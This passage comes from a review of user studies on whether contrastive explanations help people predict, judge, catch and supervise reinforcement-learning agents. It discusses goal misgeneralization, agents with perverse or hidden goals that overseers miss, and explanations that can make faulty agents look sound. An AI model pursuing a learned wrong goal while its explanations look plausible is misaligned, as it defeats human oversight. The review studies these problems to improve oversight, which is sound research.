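Some of this benefit required little insight. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which the researchers had introduced as the AI's prediction of its future score. More impressively, eight people noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned by the same kind of rule as drSARSA, so its estimates included random attacks on friends that it no longer made after training. This problem would have been hard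 to spot by watching the agent, and all eight people had seen the reward bars. But about 60 people saw the bars, so most of them missed the problem.

Nobody's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, whatever explanation they saw. When the agent made a surprising choice, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both tried to weigh everything they had seen. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

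Gajcin and Dusparic found that people correctly predicted an agent's action 76.2 per cent of the time after seeing counterfactual states from RACCER, and 70.9 per cent after seeing those from GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.019). The 121 participants studied two agents that had to shoot a dragon. For each agent, they saw ten situations, each with two counterfactual states in which the agent would have chopped down an obstacle or fired. They then predicted its action in ten new situations without explanations.

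This difference is modest, given how often GANterfactual-RL's states failed to make the agent choose the foil. Gajcin and Dusparic showed people only realistic states, which hid another of GANterfactual-RL's weaknesses. They had no group without explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the 76 per cent came from knowing the game, since some situations have an obvious answer. HIGHLIGHTS mostly selected moments when the agent should shoot, so the researchers had to modify it to get more variety.

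In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) scored why-not questions separately. Their tool explains the behavior of robot teams in which each robot sees only what is nearby. When a user asks why two robots didn't complete a task, the tool compares the situation with simulated runs in which they did, and lists the conditions that were missing or may have been missing. Twenty-one participants read such an answer about one map, then predicted what would happen on another. They got significantly more predictions right than with an older method adapted to teams, which never marked a condition as uncertain.

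However, the answer nearly told people what to predict. Someone who reads that task B may have to come first only has to check whether B is complete on the new map. Each person also answered just two why-not questions per method. The study shows that people can apply a clear answer to a similar case. This helps them operate a team of robots, but it tells them little about what the robots are pursuing.

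### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues asked people which of two things an agent prioritised, such as speed or the right-hand lane, or whether it prioritised both equally. After exclusions, 127 people judged four driving agents and 159 judged three Pac-Man agents. Some watched short videos of each agent, while others saw still images with reward bars. In both games, people with reward bars did significantly better than people with videos, even though they saw less of the agent's behaviour. Using HIGHLIGHTS rather than random selection to choose which moments to show made a significant difference only for people who watched Pac-Man videos.

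People found it much harder to tell apart priorities that were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. People who watched videos ranked these two priorities correctly 18 or 26 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the moments to show. People with reward bars were right 44 or 55 per cent of the time. For a Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts slightly more than ordinary pills, no group was right more than 31 per cent of the time, so even people with reward bars did no better than guessing.

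The reward bars also had a built-in advantage. The researchers couldn't determine the Pac-Man agents' priorities from the points for each item alone, because the maze contains far more ordinary pills than anything else. They therefore used the agents' Q-values as well as their actions to work out the right answers. The bars display those same Q-values, so anyone who could read the chart could often find the answer there. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well.

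Amitai and colleagues used the same kind of question to test COViz, which uses videos to show what followed the agent's action and what would have followed the foil. In their first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation for all three driving agents. In the second, 49 people each saw a different kind for each agent.

| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
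| Summary videos only | 31% | Not tested |
| Outcomes of the fact and the foil | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than everything else in both studies. Amitai and colleagues don't state the chance level, which is needed to judge the other scores. It was probably 33 per cent, with COViz's participants choosing between the two priorities and "cares about both the same". Septon and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, offered that third answer in their study. With only two answers, chance would be 50 per cent, and the scores of 42 and 45 per cent, which Amitai and colleagues call better than random, would be worse than guessing.

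That standard is still lenient, because none of the three COViz agents valued two things equally and the third answer would always have been wrong. A participant who ignored it and guessed at random between the other two would have scored 50 per cent on average, and only the combination scored higher than that.

The researchers think the combination worked because the bars show why the agent chose an action and the videos show what the choice leads to. It helped most with an agent whose two main rewards, for changing lanes and for keeping right, tended to go together. But a caption in the paper suggests that the chart shown alone had bars only for the chosen action, while the combined version added bars for the foil. If so, some of the gain may have come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from the video. Practice may also have contributed in the second study, where participants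 always saw the combination last, after practising on the other two. The first study did not have this problem.

Counterfactual frames have no labels such as "speed" or "power pills", so people must infer an agent's priorities from what changes in the picture. Huber and colleagues showed 81 people five important moments from each of three Pac-Man agents and asked them to choose up to two objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and they kept the point if they also chose Pac-Man.

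People who saw only the moments averaged 0.80 points out of 3. Those who also saw frames from Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's frames averaged 1.65, significantly more than either of the other groups. Picking one of the six objects at random would average 0.5 points, and picking two would average 0.2, so every group did better than guessing.

People who saw Olson and colleagues' frames scored somewhat higher than people who saw no frames. Huber and colleagues had expected the frames to mislead people, because the frames seldom made these agents choose the foil. A frame that is wrong about the agent's action may still draw attention to an object that matters.

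The advantage of GANterfactual-RL is probably real, but the groups were not quite comparable. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with the older frames and none from the group that saw only the moments. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the frames, which could apply only to the two groups that were given them. The 23 people left in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more diligent on average than those who saw only the moments.

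### Identifying the goal

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions. Each question showed one game screen with one explanation, and the participant had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

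None of the four explanations answered a why-not question, so the results are only indirect evidence about such answers. One explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. Another described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. A third stated the agent's next action in words, and the fourth explained that action with a saliency map. The table combines the published figures for answers that people called "confident" or "very confident".

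| Explanation | Correct, all goals | Correct, agent that lost lives | Confident answers (of 400) | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | About 45% | 271 | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 50.5% | 180 | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | Close to 25% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 25% at most | 188 | 24% |

The most successful explanation was also the one most like watching the agent play. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain statement of the next action can serve as a baseline, and by that standard the saliency maps added nothing. For each of the four goals, people who saw a saliency map chose some wrong goal more often than the right one.

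The agent that tried to lose lives is the nearest case in these studies to an agent with a perverse goal. With the training video, about half the answers were one of two sensible goals, hunting ghosts (28) or surviving (21). An agent that runs towards ghosts can look like one that wants to eat them. An overseer with the best of these explanations would have missed the perverse goal more than half the time, even when choosing from a list of four goals that included it.

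People did slightly better with the expected rewards, but for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. One agent lost half a point for every step it stayed alive. It was the only agent with a negative reward, so participants could identify it from the minus sign without understanding anything else. Giving points for each lost life could have produced much the same behaviour without the minus sign. On the three goals with positive rewards, people who saw the expected rewards did little better than guessing.

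Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is acting sensibly. When participants knew only the agent's next action, they chose the goal "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, though each was the right answer 100 times. This is weak evidence for such a preference, because participants chose another sensible goal, eating energy pills and ghosts, even less often than "lose a life", at 59 times. If people are reluctant to suspect a perverse goal, that would be a serious problem for oversight.

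Reward forecasts and saliency maps may still be useful in other settings, despite these low scores. Participants in this study judged each agent from a single moment, whereas Amitai and colleagues showed their participants four moments, Huber and colleagues five, and Septon and colleagues five or eight. Several participants also found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals.

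### Satisfaction, confidence and accuracy

People's ratings of explanations are often a poor guide to which ones help them answer accurately. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people found the expected rewards the hardest to understand and use, but were more accurate with them than with the saliency maps or the next action. They said they understood the next action almost as well as the training video (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), but their accuracy with it was 24 percentage points lower. Among people who saw only the next action, the most confident did especially badly, and 21 per cent of their "very confident" answers were correct.

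In COViz's first study, people who saw only the summary videos were the most satisfied, at 5.4 out of 7, and the least accurate. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, so the safest reading is that satisfaction did not indicate who had learned more. In the second study, accuracy was lowest with the outcome videos and highest with the combination, yet 28 of the 49 participants ranked the outcome videos first and 26 ranked the combination last. One person called the combination "too confusing for me". People may have disliked it because using two explanations took more effort.

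Huber and colleagues' participants seem to have disliked the counterfactual frames. People who saw only the original moments were significantly more satisfied than those who also saw frames from the older method. A one-sided test of whether GANterfactual-RL's frames increased satisfaction gave p = 0.996, and a value that close to 1 means that satisfaction was probably lower. Some participants complained about visual errors in the frames.

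Ratings and accuracy sometimes rise together. Gajcin and Dusparic's participants found RACCER's states more useful, detailed and complete than GANterfactual-RL's, and predicted the agents better with them. Boggess and colleagues' participants rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales. Madumal and colleagues' participants predicted the agent better with short causal answers than with no explanation, and gave the answers higher ratings for detail, but did not report understanding the agent significantly better.

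The causal answers didn't significantly increase trust in the StarCraft agent either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. This isn't a failure for oversight, and we can't tell from a study with one agent whether people's trust is well placed.

### From an agent's aims to a decision about it

The gains largely disappear when people have to decide what to do about an agent, as an overseer must. After Huber and colleagues' participants had identified the objects that mattered to each Pac-Man agent, they chose which of two agents should play for them, first to earn points and then to survive. They could look again at the same explanations and their own descriptions of the agents, but neither kind of counterfactual frame improved their choices.

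Part of the difficulty is that knowing an agent's aim doesn't tell people how well that aim serves their own. The agent rewarded for staying alive lasted about 6,490 steps but scored only 944 points, while the agent that hunted blue ghosts lasted about 710 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect a player who survives longer to earn more. Someone with that expectation could identify both aims correctly and still choose the lower-scoring agent.

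Gajcin and Dusparic gave participants a choice that looked easier. One agent walked round walls to keep costs down, and the other chopped through them to finish sooner. Participants had to say which agent they would use to save money and which to save time. They chose correctly 53 per cent of the time with RACCER's states and 59 per cent with GANterfactual-RL's, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The explanations included states in which each agent would chop something down, but people studied the agents one after the other and may have struggled to remember which was which.

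The clearest gains came when the explanation showed something close to the answer. Reward bars are labeled with the priorities that people had to rank, and the robot explanations included the condition they had to check. Huber and colleagues' result is more impressive because their participants had to infer the important object from changes in a picture. But the agents in that study had very different rewards, and one earned points only for power pills. A misaligned agent may differ from a good one in a single term of its reward, and Septon and colleagues' participants were much less accurate when two priorities were close.

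Most tests of what an agent values also gave people a list of possible answers. In the driving studies, the lists came from the rewards the designers had chosen. Someone judging the motorway agent that cuts in could get full marks on such a list without learning that it ignores the driver behind. Anderson and colleagues asked an open question instead, which left room for unexpected discoveries, and eight of 124 people made one.

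## Testing whether people catch a flawed agent and find the fault

Participants in the goal studies only had to say what an agent was pursuing. An overseer deciding whether to approve an agent has to notice that something is wrong, then find the fault and get it fixed. A few studies have tested people on these tasks, with conflicting results.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

The best evidence that contrastive explanations help comes from a Space Invaders study in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Olson and colleagues trained two agents that scored almost equally. They trained one normally and masked the part of the screen showing the player's ship for the other, so that agent had no information about where its own ship was.

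They chose this fault because it was hard to spot by watching. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Masking the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were.

Sixty people with no expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes, then watched one full game by each agent. The researchers told them that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning. Participants had to say which agent it was, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

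They then studied 20 moments, ten from each agent, without knowing which agent was which. For each moment they saw the original frame, a frame in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently, and a copy with the differences highlighted. They ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. For half the participants, a neural network generated the alternative frames. The other half saw the most similar recorded frames in which the agent had taken a different action. At the end, everyone saw a chart of their ticks for each agent and answered the first two questions again.

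| Group (30 people each) | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Named the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames, before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated frames, after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Recorded frames, before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Recorded frames, after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Guessing would identify both the right agent and the right fault one time in eight, or for seven or eight of 60 people, but at first nobody got both right. The participants had just watched both agents steer the ship competently, so they had probably ruled out the true answer. The generated frames overcame that belief for 18 people. Five people answered correctly with recorded frames, about as many as would by guessing.

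These counts are a better guide than the published p-values, which contradict each other. One passage reports that recorded frames made people significantly more successful (p = 0.0009), even though the number who chose the right agent fell from 19 to 14. A later passage gives p = 0.14 for the same decrease.

The same people answered twice, so the comparison depends on how many changed their answers. In the group with generated frames, only three people didn't have the right agent at the end, so at most three can have switched away from the right answer, and at least ten must have switched to it. Even the least favourable split, 13 against 3, would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The fall of five with recorded frames could easily be chance.

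### What made the frames work

The frames may not have caused the improvement on the second attempt, because participants had also had at least ten more minutes to think and a list of objects to think about. But the group with recorded frames had these too, and only 14 of them chose the right agent, so the generated frames were clearly better than the recorded ones. It is less clear how much better they were than no frames, because no group tried again without any, and the recorded frames may have misled people.

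The ship's position probably explains the difference. In the generated frames for the flawed agent, the ship never moved. The agent's choices didn't depend on the ship's position, so the network didn't have to change it to produce a frame for a different action. The recorded frames came from other moments of play, when the ship was often somewhere else, so they made it look as if the agent's choices did depend on the ship's position.

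Generated frames can be useful in this way even if, as Huber and colleagues found, they seldom make such an agent choose the foil. An object that stayed in the same place in frame after frame revealed the fault.

The chart made this pattern easy to see. Anyone who had ticked "ship" less often for one agent could use the chart to identify both the agent and the fault. Olson and colleagues showed the chart instead of letting people go back over the examples and videos, because people in preliminary trials had felt overwhelmed when they could do so. One participant with generated frames said the chart had influenced them more than anything else. The result is therefore evidence for the frames, the highlights, the list of objects and the chart together. An overseer who has only the frames would have to think of counting which objects change.

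### When seeing the better action does not help

Gajcin and Dusparic found no such benefit when they tested ACTER, their method for finding actions that would have prevented a failure. Sixty people studied ten crashes by an agent driving on a motorway. One group saw which earlier action had been decisive and what the agent could have done instead, while the other saw only the decisive action. Both groups then watched nine new crashes without explanations and had to find the decisive action in each and correct it.

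| Task | Shown the alternative | Shown only the decisive action |
|---|---|---|
| Found the decisive action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected it | 17.03% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, these figures amount to 115 against 114 correct answers out of 270, and 46 against 50. People learned nothing measurable from the alternatives, but those who saw them were significantly more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.034). They also rated the explanations as more useful, more detailed and easier to act on. Towers and colleagues' participants were similarly overconfident about the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents.

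The two studies used different comparisons, which accounts for part of the disagreement. Olson and colleagues compared the same people before and after they saw explanations. In the ACTER study, both groups learned which action was decisive, so the study tested only whether adding the alternative helped. Without a group that saw no explanations, we can't tell whether either kind helped.

The nature of the fault probably matters more. The Space Invaders agent had one fault that affected every moment participants examined, so each frame gave them more evidence of it. The motorway crashes may each have had a different cause, and learning that the agent should have slowed down before one crash doesn't help with another that it could have avoided only by changing lanes. To do well on new crashes, people would have needed a general rule about how the agent drives, which ACTER doesn't provide. They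 also took the test without the explanations, while the Space Invaders participants answered questions about the agents they had just studied and could see a chart of their own notes.

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex for non-experts, who had to follow a chain of actions rather than examine one state at a time. Gajcin and Dusparic also chose test crashes that only one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented, so participants got no credit for a sensible suggestion that fell just short. A fairer test of ACTER would use crashes with a common cause, such as the agent never accounting for cars on its right, and then ask people what the agent keeps getting wrong.

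### Finding what threw the agent off

Singh and colleagues also used counterfactual states and found a large benefit. Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail, in four scenarios, to make coffee from invented recipes with ingredients such as lava. The researchers had trained each agent in a fixed environment, then changed something in it. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

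Both groups saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to take the right action.

| What the researchers had done | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
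| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The images didn't slow people down, and participants who had them found the task less demanding. But Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the agents too narrowly, so that small changes would make them fail. Each agent had trained in only one version of its surroundings, so an image of what it was trained to expect was probably close to a picture of the original scene. Participants could then find the answer by spotting the difference. An agent trained in a thousand kitchens would have no single original scene for the image to show.

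In the hardest scenario, which is also the most relevant to oversight, the agent had come to depend on an object unrelated to its task, much as the Pong agent depended on its opponent's paddle. Even with the images, nearly three-quarters of participants missed this dependence.

Participants also knew that the robot had failed and that someone had tampered with its surroundings, so the study tested diagnosis rather than detection. Those who saw the images reported more trust in the system (p = 0.034), although they had only seen it fail.

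### Rejecting an update that made things worse

An overseer who finds a fault will usually ask for a repair, and then must decide whether the repaired agent is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this decision with contrastive explanations that compared two whole policies rather than an action and a foil.

Participants corrected the mistakes of an agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. The system then proposed replacing the agent with a similar policy from a small pre-trained set, choosing the one that best matched the corrections. This happened five times. For one group, the system adopted every update automatically, without showing a demonstration, and 65 per cent of these updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards.

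The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side before accepting or rejecting each update. One group watched them on the board it had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The analysis covered 280 people.

When an update was harmful overall, people who had seen the board with the biggest difference kept the better policy 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who had seen the corrected board again kept it only 42.0 per cent of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. They had seen their own correction work but couldn't see what had got worse elsewhere. Solomon and colleagues also blame a tendency to assume that feedback always helps, which persisted even though they had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse.

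People who had seen the corrected board again were better at recognising improvements on that board (89.8 against 77.7 per cent). They also rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Checking a repair only on the case that prompted it is risky, because the check feels informative but misses most of the harm.

The better method used the true scoring rule, which participants also knew, to find the most revealing board. It could therefore miss any harm that the rule left out, which matters for misaligned agents. Tools that rank moments by the agent's own values have a similar limitation.

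### Telling people what a robot has not learned

Only one study here concerns repairing a misaligned reward, and its explanations were not contrastive. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug by guiding the arm by hand. The robot had already learned a reward from demonstrations that gave too little weight to its distance from either people or a laptop.

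Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In the first, the robot gave no guidance. In the second, it first carried the mug the way it had learned to. In the third, it indicated what it was uncertain about, such as its distance from the laptop. The researchers then retrained the reward and measured how much better or worse the resulting movements were, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and the best.

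| Guidance | Average change |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Robot shows what it has learned | −0.016 |
| Robot names what it is uncertain about | +0.021 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and the explanation is only partly responsible for them. When the robot had named a feature, the learning algorithm gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward slightly worse (−0.017). When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly. The explanation helped mainly because it let the researchers know what people were trying to teach, which justified the weighting.

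Another result is more relevant to oversight. After watching the robot carry the mug, participants often focused on the wrong feature in their demonstrations, while nearly all of them focused on the right one after an explanation. But the researchers had made sure that every explanation was correct. People who follow explanations this readily might also follow a wrong one and correct something that wasn't broken.

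### How many alarms would be true

These studies don't show how often an overseer who rejects an agent would be right. That depends on how many agents are flawed and on how often people reject good ones. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 agents, of which 20 are flawed. They catch 90 per cent of the flawed agents and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
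|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged agents are flawed, or about one in six. The review is still useful, because an agent that passes has a 0.2 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with 2 per cent before the review. A flag is a reason to test an agent further, because rejecting every flagged agent would discard 98 good ones.

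In the Space Invaders study, 27 of the 30 people who saw generated frames chose the right agent, which is also 90 per cent. That figure doesn't belong in this table because participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, so they only had to decide which looked worse. Three people could all find the flawed agent slightly more suspicious than the sound one, but if they reviewed the agents one at a time, the first might reject both, the second approve both, and the third reject only the flawed one. All three would still choose correctly if asked which of the two was faulty.

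Signal detection theory gives a rough conversion. Under its usual assumptions, the share of correct answers in a two-way choice is

P = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. A score of 90 per cent gives d′ = 1.81, while reviewers who caught 90 per cent of flawed agents with 10 per cent false alarms would have d′ = 2.56. At 1.81, reviewers who still wanted to catch 18 of the 20 flawed agents would have to flag about 30 per cent of the sound ones. That gives 18 true alarms among about 310. If they held false alarms to 10 per cent, they would catch only 14 of the 20.

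Even this estimate is generous. All 30 people judged the same two agents, so the study provides some evidence of how people vary but almost none of how agents vary. Other sound agents might look far more suspicious than the one in the study. Reviewers also wouldn't know that a fault existed, or that it was a kind of blindness. To measure the rates in the table, researchers would have to show people one agent at a time from a varied set of mostly sound agents. Solomon and colleagues came closer than most, since their participants judged a mixture of good and bad updates.

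*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) does report false alarms in its study of a tool called LangXRL. The tool works out how an agent's decision would change if the agent hadn't observed a particular object, then describes the causes in words. The researchers overrode ten decisions by self-driving cars in a simulator and asked seven developers to report anything abnormal.

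Between them, the developers found 61 of a possible 70 overridden decisions, or 87 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when they used an older kind of explanation. They also reported 33 other decisions, and fellow practitioners agreed that 27 of those were abnormal, so only six of the 94 reports were false alarms. That is impressive for a small group of experts, but the false-alarm rate is unknown because Wu and colleagues don't report how many normal decisions the developers checked and correctly ignored.

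### Planted faults and faults that arise in training

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer. But a planted fault can be easier to catch than a real one. When Wu and colleagues overrode a car's decision, the new action did not come from the car's policy, so an explanation based on the policy was unlikely to fit it. One developer said abnormal decisions were easy to spot in the StarCraft version of the task because their explanations weren't logical. A misaligned policy's harmful actions come from the policy itself, so their explanations may fit perfectly.

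The 27 extra reports are more relevant, because they describe bad decisions the cars had made themselves. One user also learned from the explanations that a car always ignored bicycles coming from the right. Training had produced these faults, which could be dangerous. But the researchers didn't establish whether any of the cars were pursuing the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned the wrong goal without anyone planting it. In the game CoinRun, an agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, and it has to get past enemies and obstacles to do so. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, even though the reward was correct.

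Such a fault doesn't show in ordinary play. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the intended goal and the learned one lead to different behaviour from levels where they lead to the same behaviour. On a level of the second kind, an overseer could ask why the agent ran right rather than left and be told that the coin was that way, which is true but isn't why the agent ran right. The useful question is why it ran right *rather than going back for the coin*, which makes sense only on a level where the coin is behind the agent.

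No published study seems to have tested whether why-not explanations help people catch a policy that became misaligned in this way. Several come close:

- The crashes in the ACTER study came from a policy with no planted fault. The alternatives didn't help there, but participants already knew that the car had crashed, and the cause may have been incompetence.
- In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), users watched a trained policy fail in changed surroundings and named the feature they thought responsible, before and after seeing a demonstration of the behaviour they wanted. The researchers chose what to change.
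- Frost and colleagues' maze agent failed by itself in a room where it hadn't trained. People had to predict what it would do, not work out what it was pursuing.
- Some of the policies in Solomon and colleagues' study were misaligned with the scoring rule, since each had trained fully on a different set of reward weights. People did catch many of the harmful updates, but the researchers had chosen the weights, and the explanation was a side-by-side video rather than an answer about an action.

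Huber and colleagues found that their frames did not improve people's choices between agents with different goals. They note that such choices take deeper analysis than telling a normal agent from a defective one. People's success in catching a blind Space Invaders agent is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a competent agent with the wrong goal.

A benchmark now in preparation could narrow this gap. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose having a language-model coding agent fix a broken agent using one explanation method, then measuring how well the repaired agent performs. They point out that earlier fault-finding studies never compared several methods on the same controlled set of faults.

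Their planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a penalty that leads an agent to hover near small treasures instead of crossing the grid to a large one. They describe several of the faults as goal misgeneralization. The researchers still introduce the cause of each fault, but the bad policy itself comes from training, which is closer to what an overseer would face.

Rachum and colleagues have not yet reported any results, and the coding agent may not be a good substitute for a person. They also cite work on auditing language models in which tools that score well by themselves often fail to help an AI investigator. They therefore plan to include a coding agent with no explanation method as a baseline that every method has to beat.

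However, every agent in the proposed benchmark is flawed, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Adding some agents without flaws, and not telling the coding agent which ones they are, would show how often an explanation leads it to change an agent that already worked.

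## Supervising an agent while it acts

A supervisor of a running agent has to accept or override each decision before it takes effect, and can't replay a moment and ask several questions about it, as someone inspecting the agent before release can. People read about four words a second, so a 24-word answer to "why didn't it brake?" takes six seconds to read, and the motorway agent makes six more decisions in that time.

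*Over-reliance* is accepting an agent's action when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is overriding it when it is right. An explanation that makes supervisors more willing to accept actions, whether right or wrong, will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

### Ships' officers and a proposed change of course

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, gave contrastive explanations to people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system. The system is a planner rather than a learned agent. Every five seconds it simulates a range of changes to course and speed and adds up seven penalties for each, including penalties for collision risk, breaches of the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and departures from the planned course. It then proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

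The tool compares this proposal with two foils: the original route and the best-scoring manoeuvre of a kind a navigator might suggest, such as turning to port or slowing down. The researchers picked the kind for each scenario. For each foil, the tool finds the criterion on which the proposal has the biggest advantage and expresses it in nautical terms, such as how close the ships will pass. It looks ahead in simulation, so the explanation appears before the ship has to turn.

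This method will nearly always find a reason to favor the proposal. The proposal has the lowest total cost, so at least one of its component costs must be lower than the foil's. The explanation never mentions a cost on which the foil does better, so a supervisor would see a plausible reason even if the planner had weighed the costs badly. The tool could add a second sentence giving the foil's biggest advantage, since it already has the figures.

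Four experienced deck officers watched videos of four encounters, two with a single vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined each proposal. They rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide. Judging by their ratings, the explanations also added to their workload. One officer paid them little attention in a simple encounter because the ship's path was clear from the map. Another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

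The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in one scenario, with two ships approaching head-on, because the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and take an alternative that broke a rule. Jose and colleagues did not define any of the proposals as wrong, so the study did not measure whether the refusals were correct. It also had no trials without explanations, and officers could pause and rewind the video. The researchers say further work is needed to determine whether explanations improve decisions to accept or reject proposals.

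One suggestion is to give explanations only on request, to save effort in simple encounters. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested a similar idea with students who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice from a decision aid. When students could choose how much information the aid showed them, they asked for more on 41 per cent of missions, especially those that seemed difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than when the amount was fixed.

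### Shorter answers and higher trust

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* measured how much a foil shortens an explanation, and then how people responded. In one example, a robot picks up its own staff card on the way to getting coffee. The full explanation lists six reasons. If someone asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, the explanation gives only two: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one. Michael Winikoff, the paper's author, ran the same comparison on 1,000 randomly generated agent programs. The typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

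He then analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.7 with contrastive explanations, significantly higher than the 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. With no explanation it was 3.3 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

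The evidence on understanding is weaker. People with contrastive explanations rated their own understanding significantly higher than people with full explanations in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). With six independent tests, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. In two scenarios, people with contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had done the right thing. In two others, people with full explanations were significantly less confident of this than people with no explanation.

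Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex put people off. If so, a short explanation without a foil might have done as well as a contrastive one, and the study can't separate the effect of the foil from the effect of length. The foil mattered in at least one scenario, where most people preferred the full explanation. The contrastive version explained why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn.

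These results may not hold for learned agents. A programmer wrote the beliefs, goals and preferences of the agents studied, and the same program chose their actions and produced the explanations. With a neural network, there is no such guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Winikoff also describes the systems as trustworthy, so higher trust in them is good. If contrastive explanations raised trust just as much when an agent was about to do something wrong, they would make supervision worse.

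### Explanations that make wrong advice easier to accept

Experiments on AI advice can test this, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of contrastive explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. In the main part of the study, most participants had help from an AI that was right on 10 of 14 tasks. Some got an ordinary explanation of why the AI's choice was good. Others read why it was better than an alternative, called a foil. The foil was either the choice a model predicted many people would make, a random exercise, or the participant's own earlier answer.

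| Explanation | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with own earlier answer | 59% | 43% |

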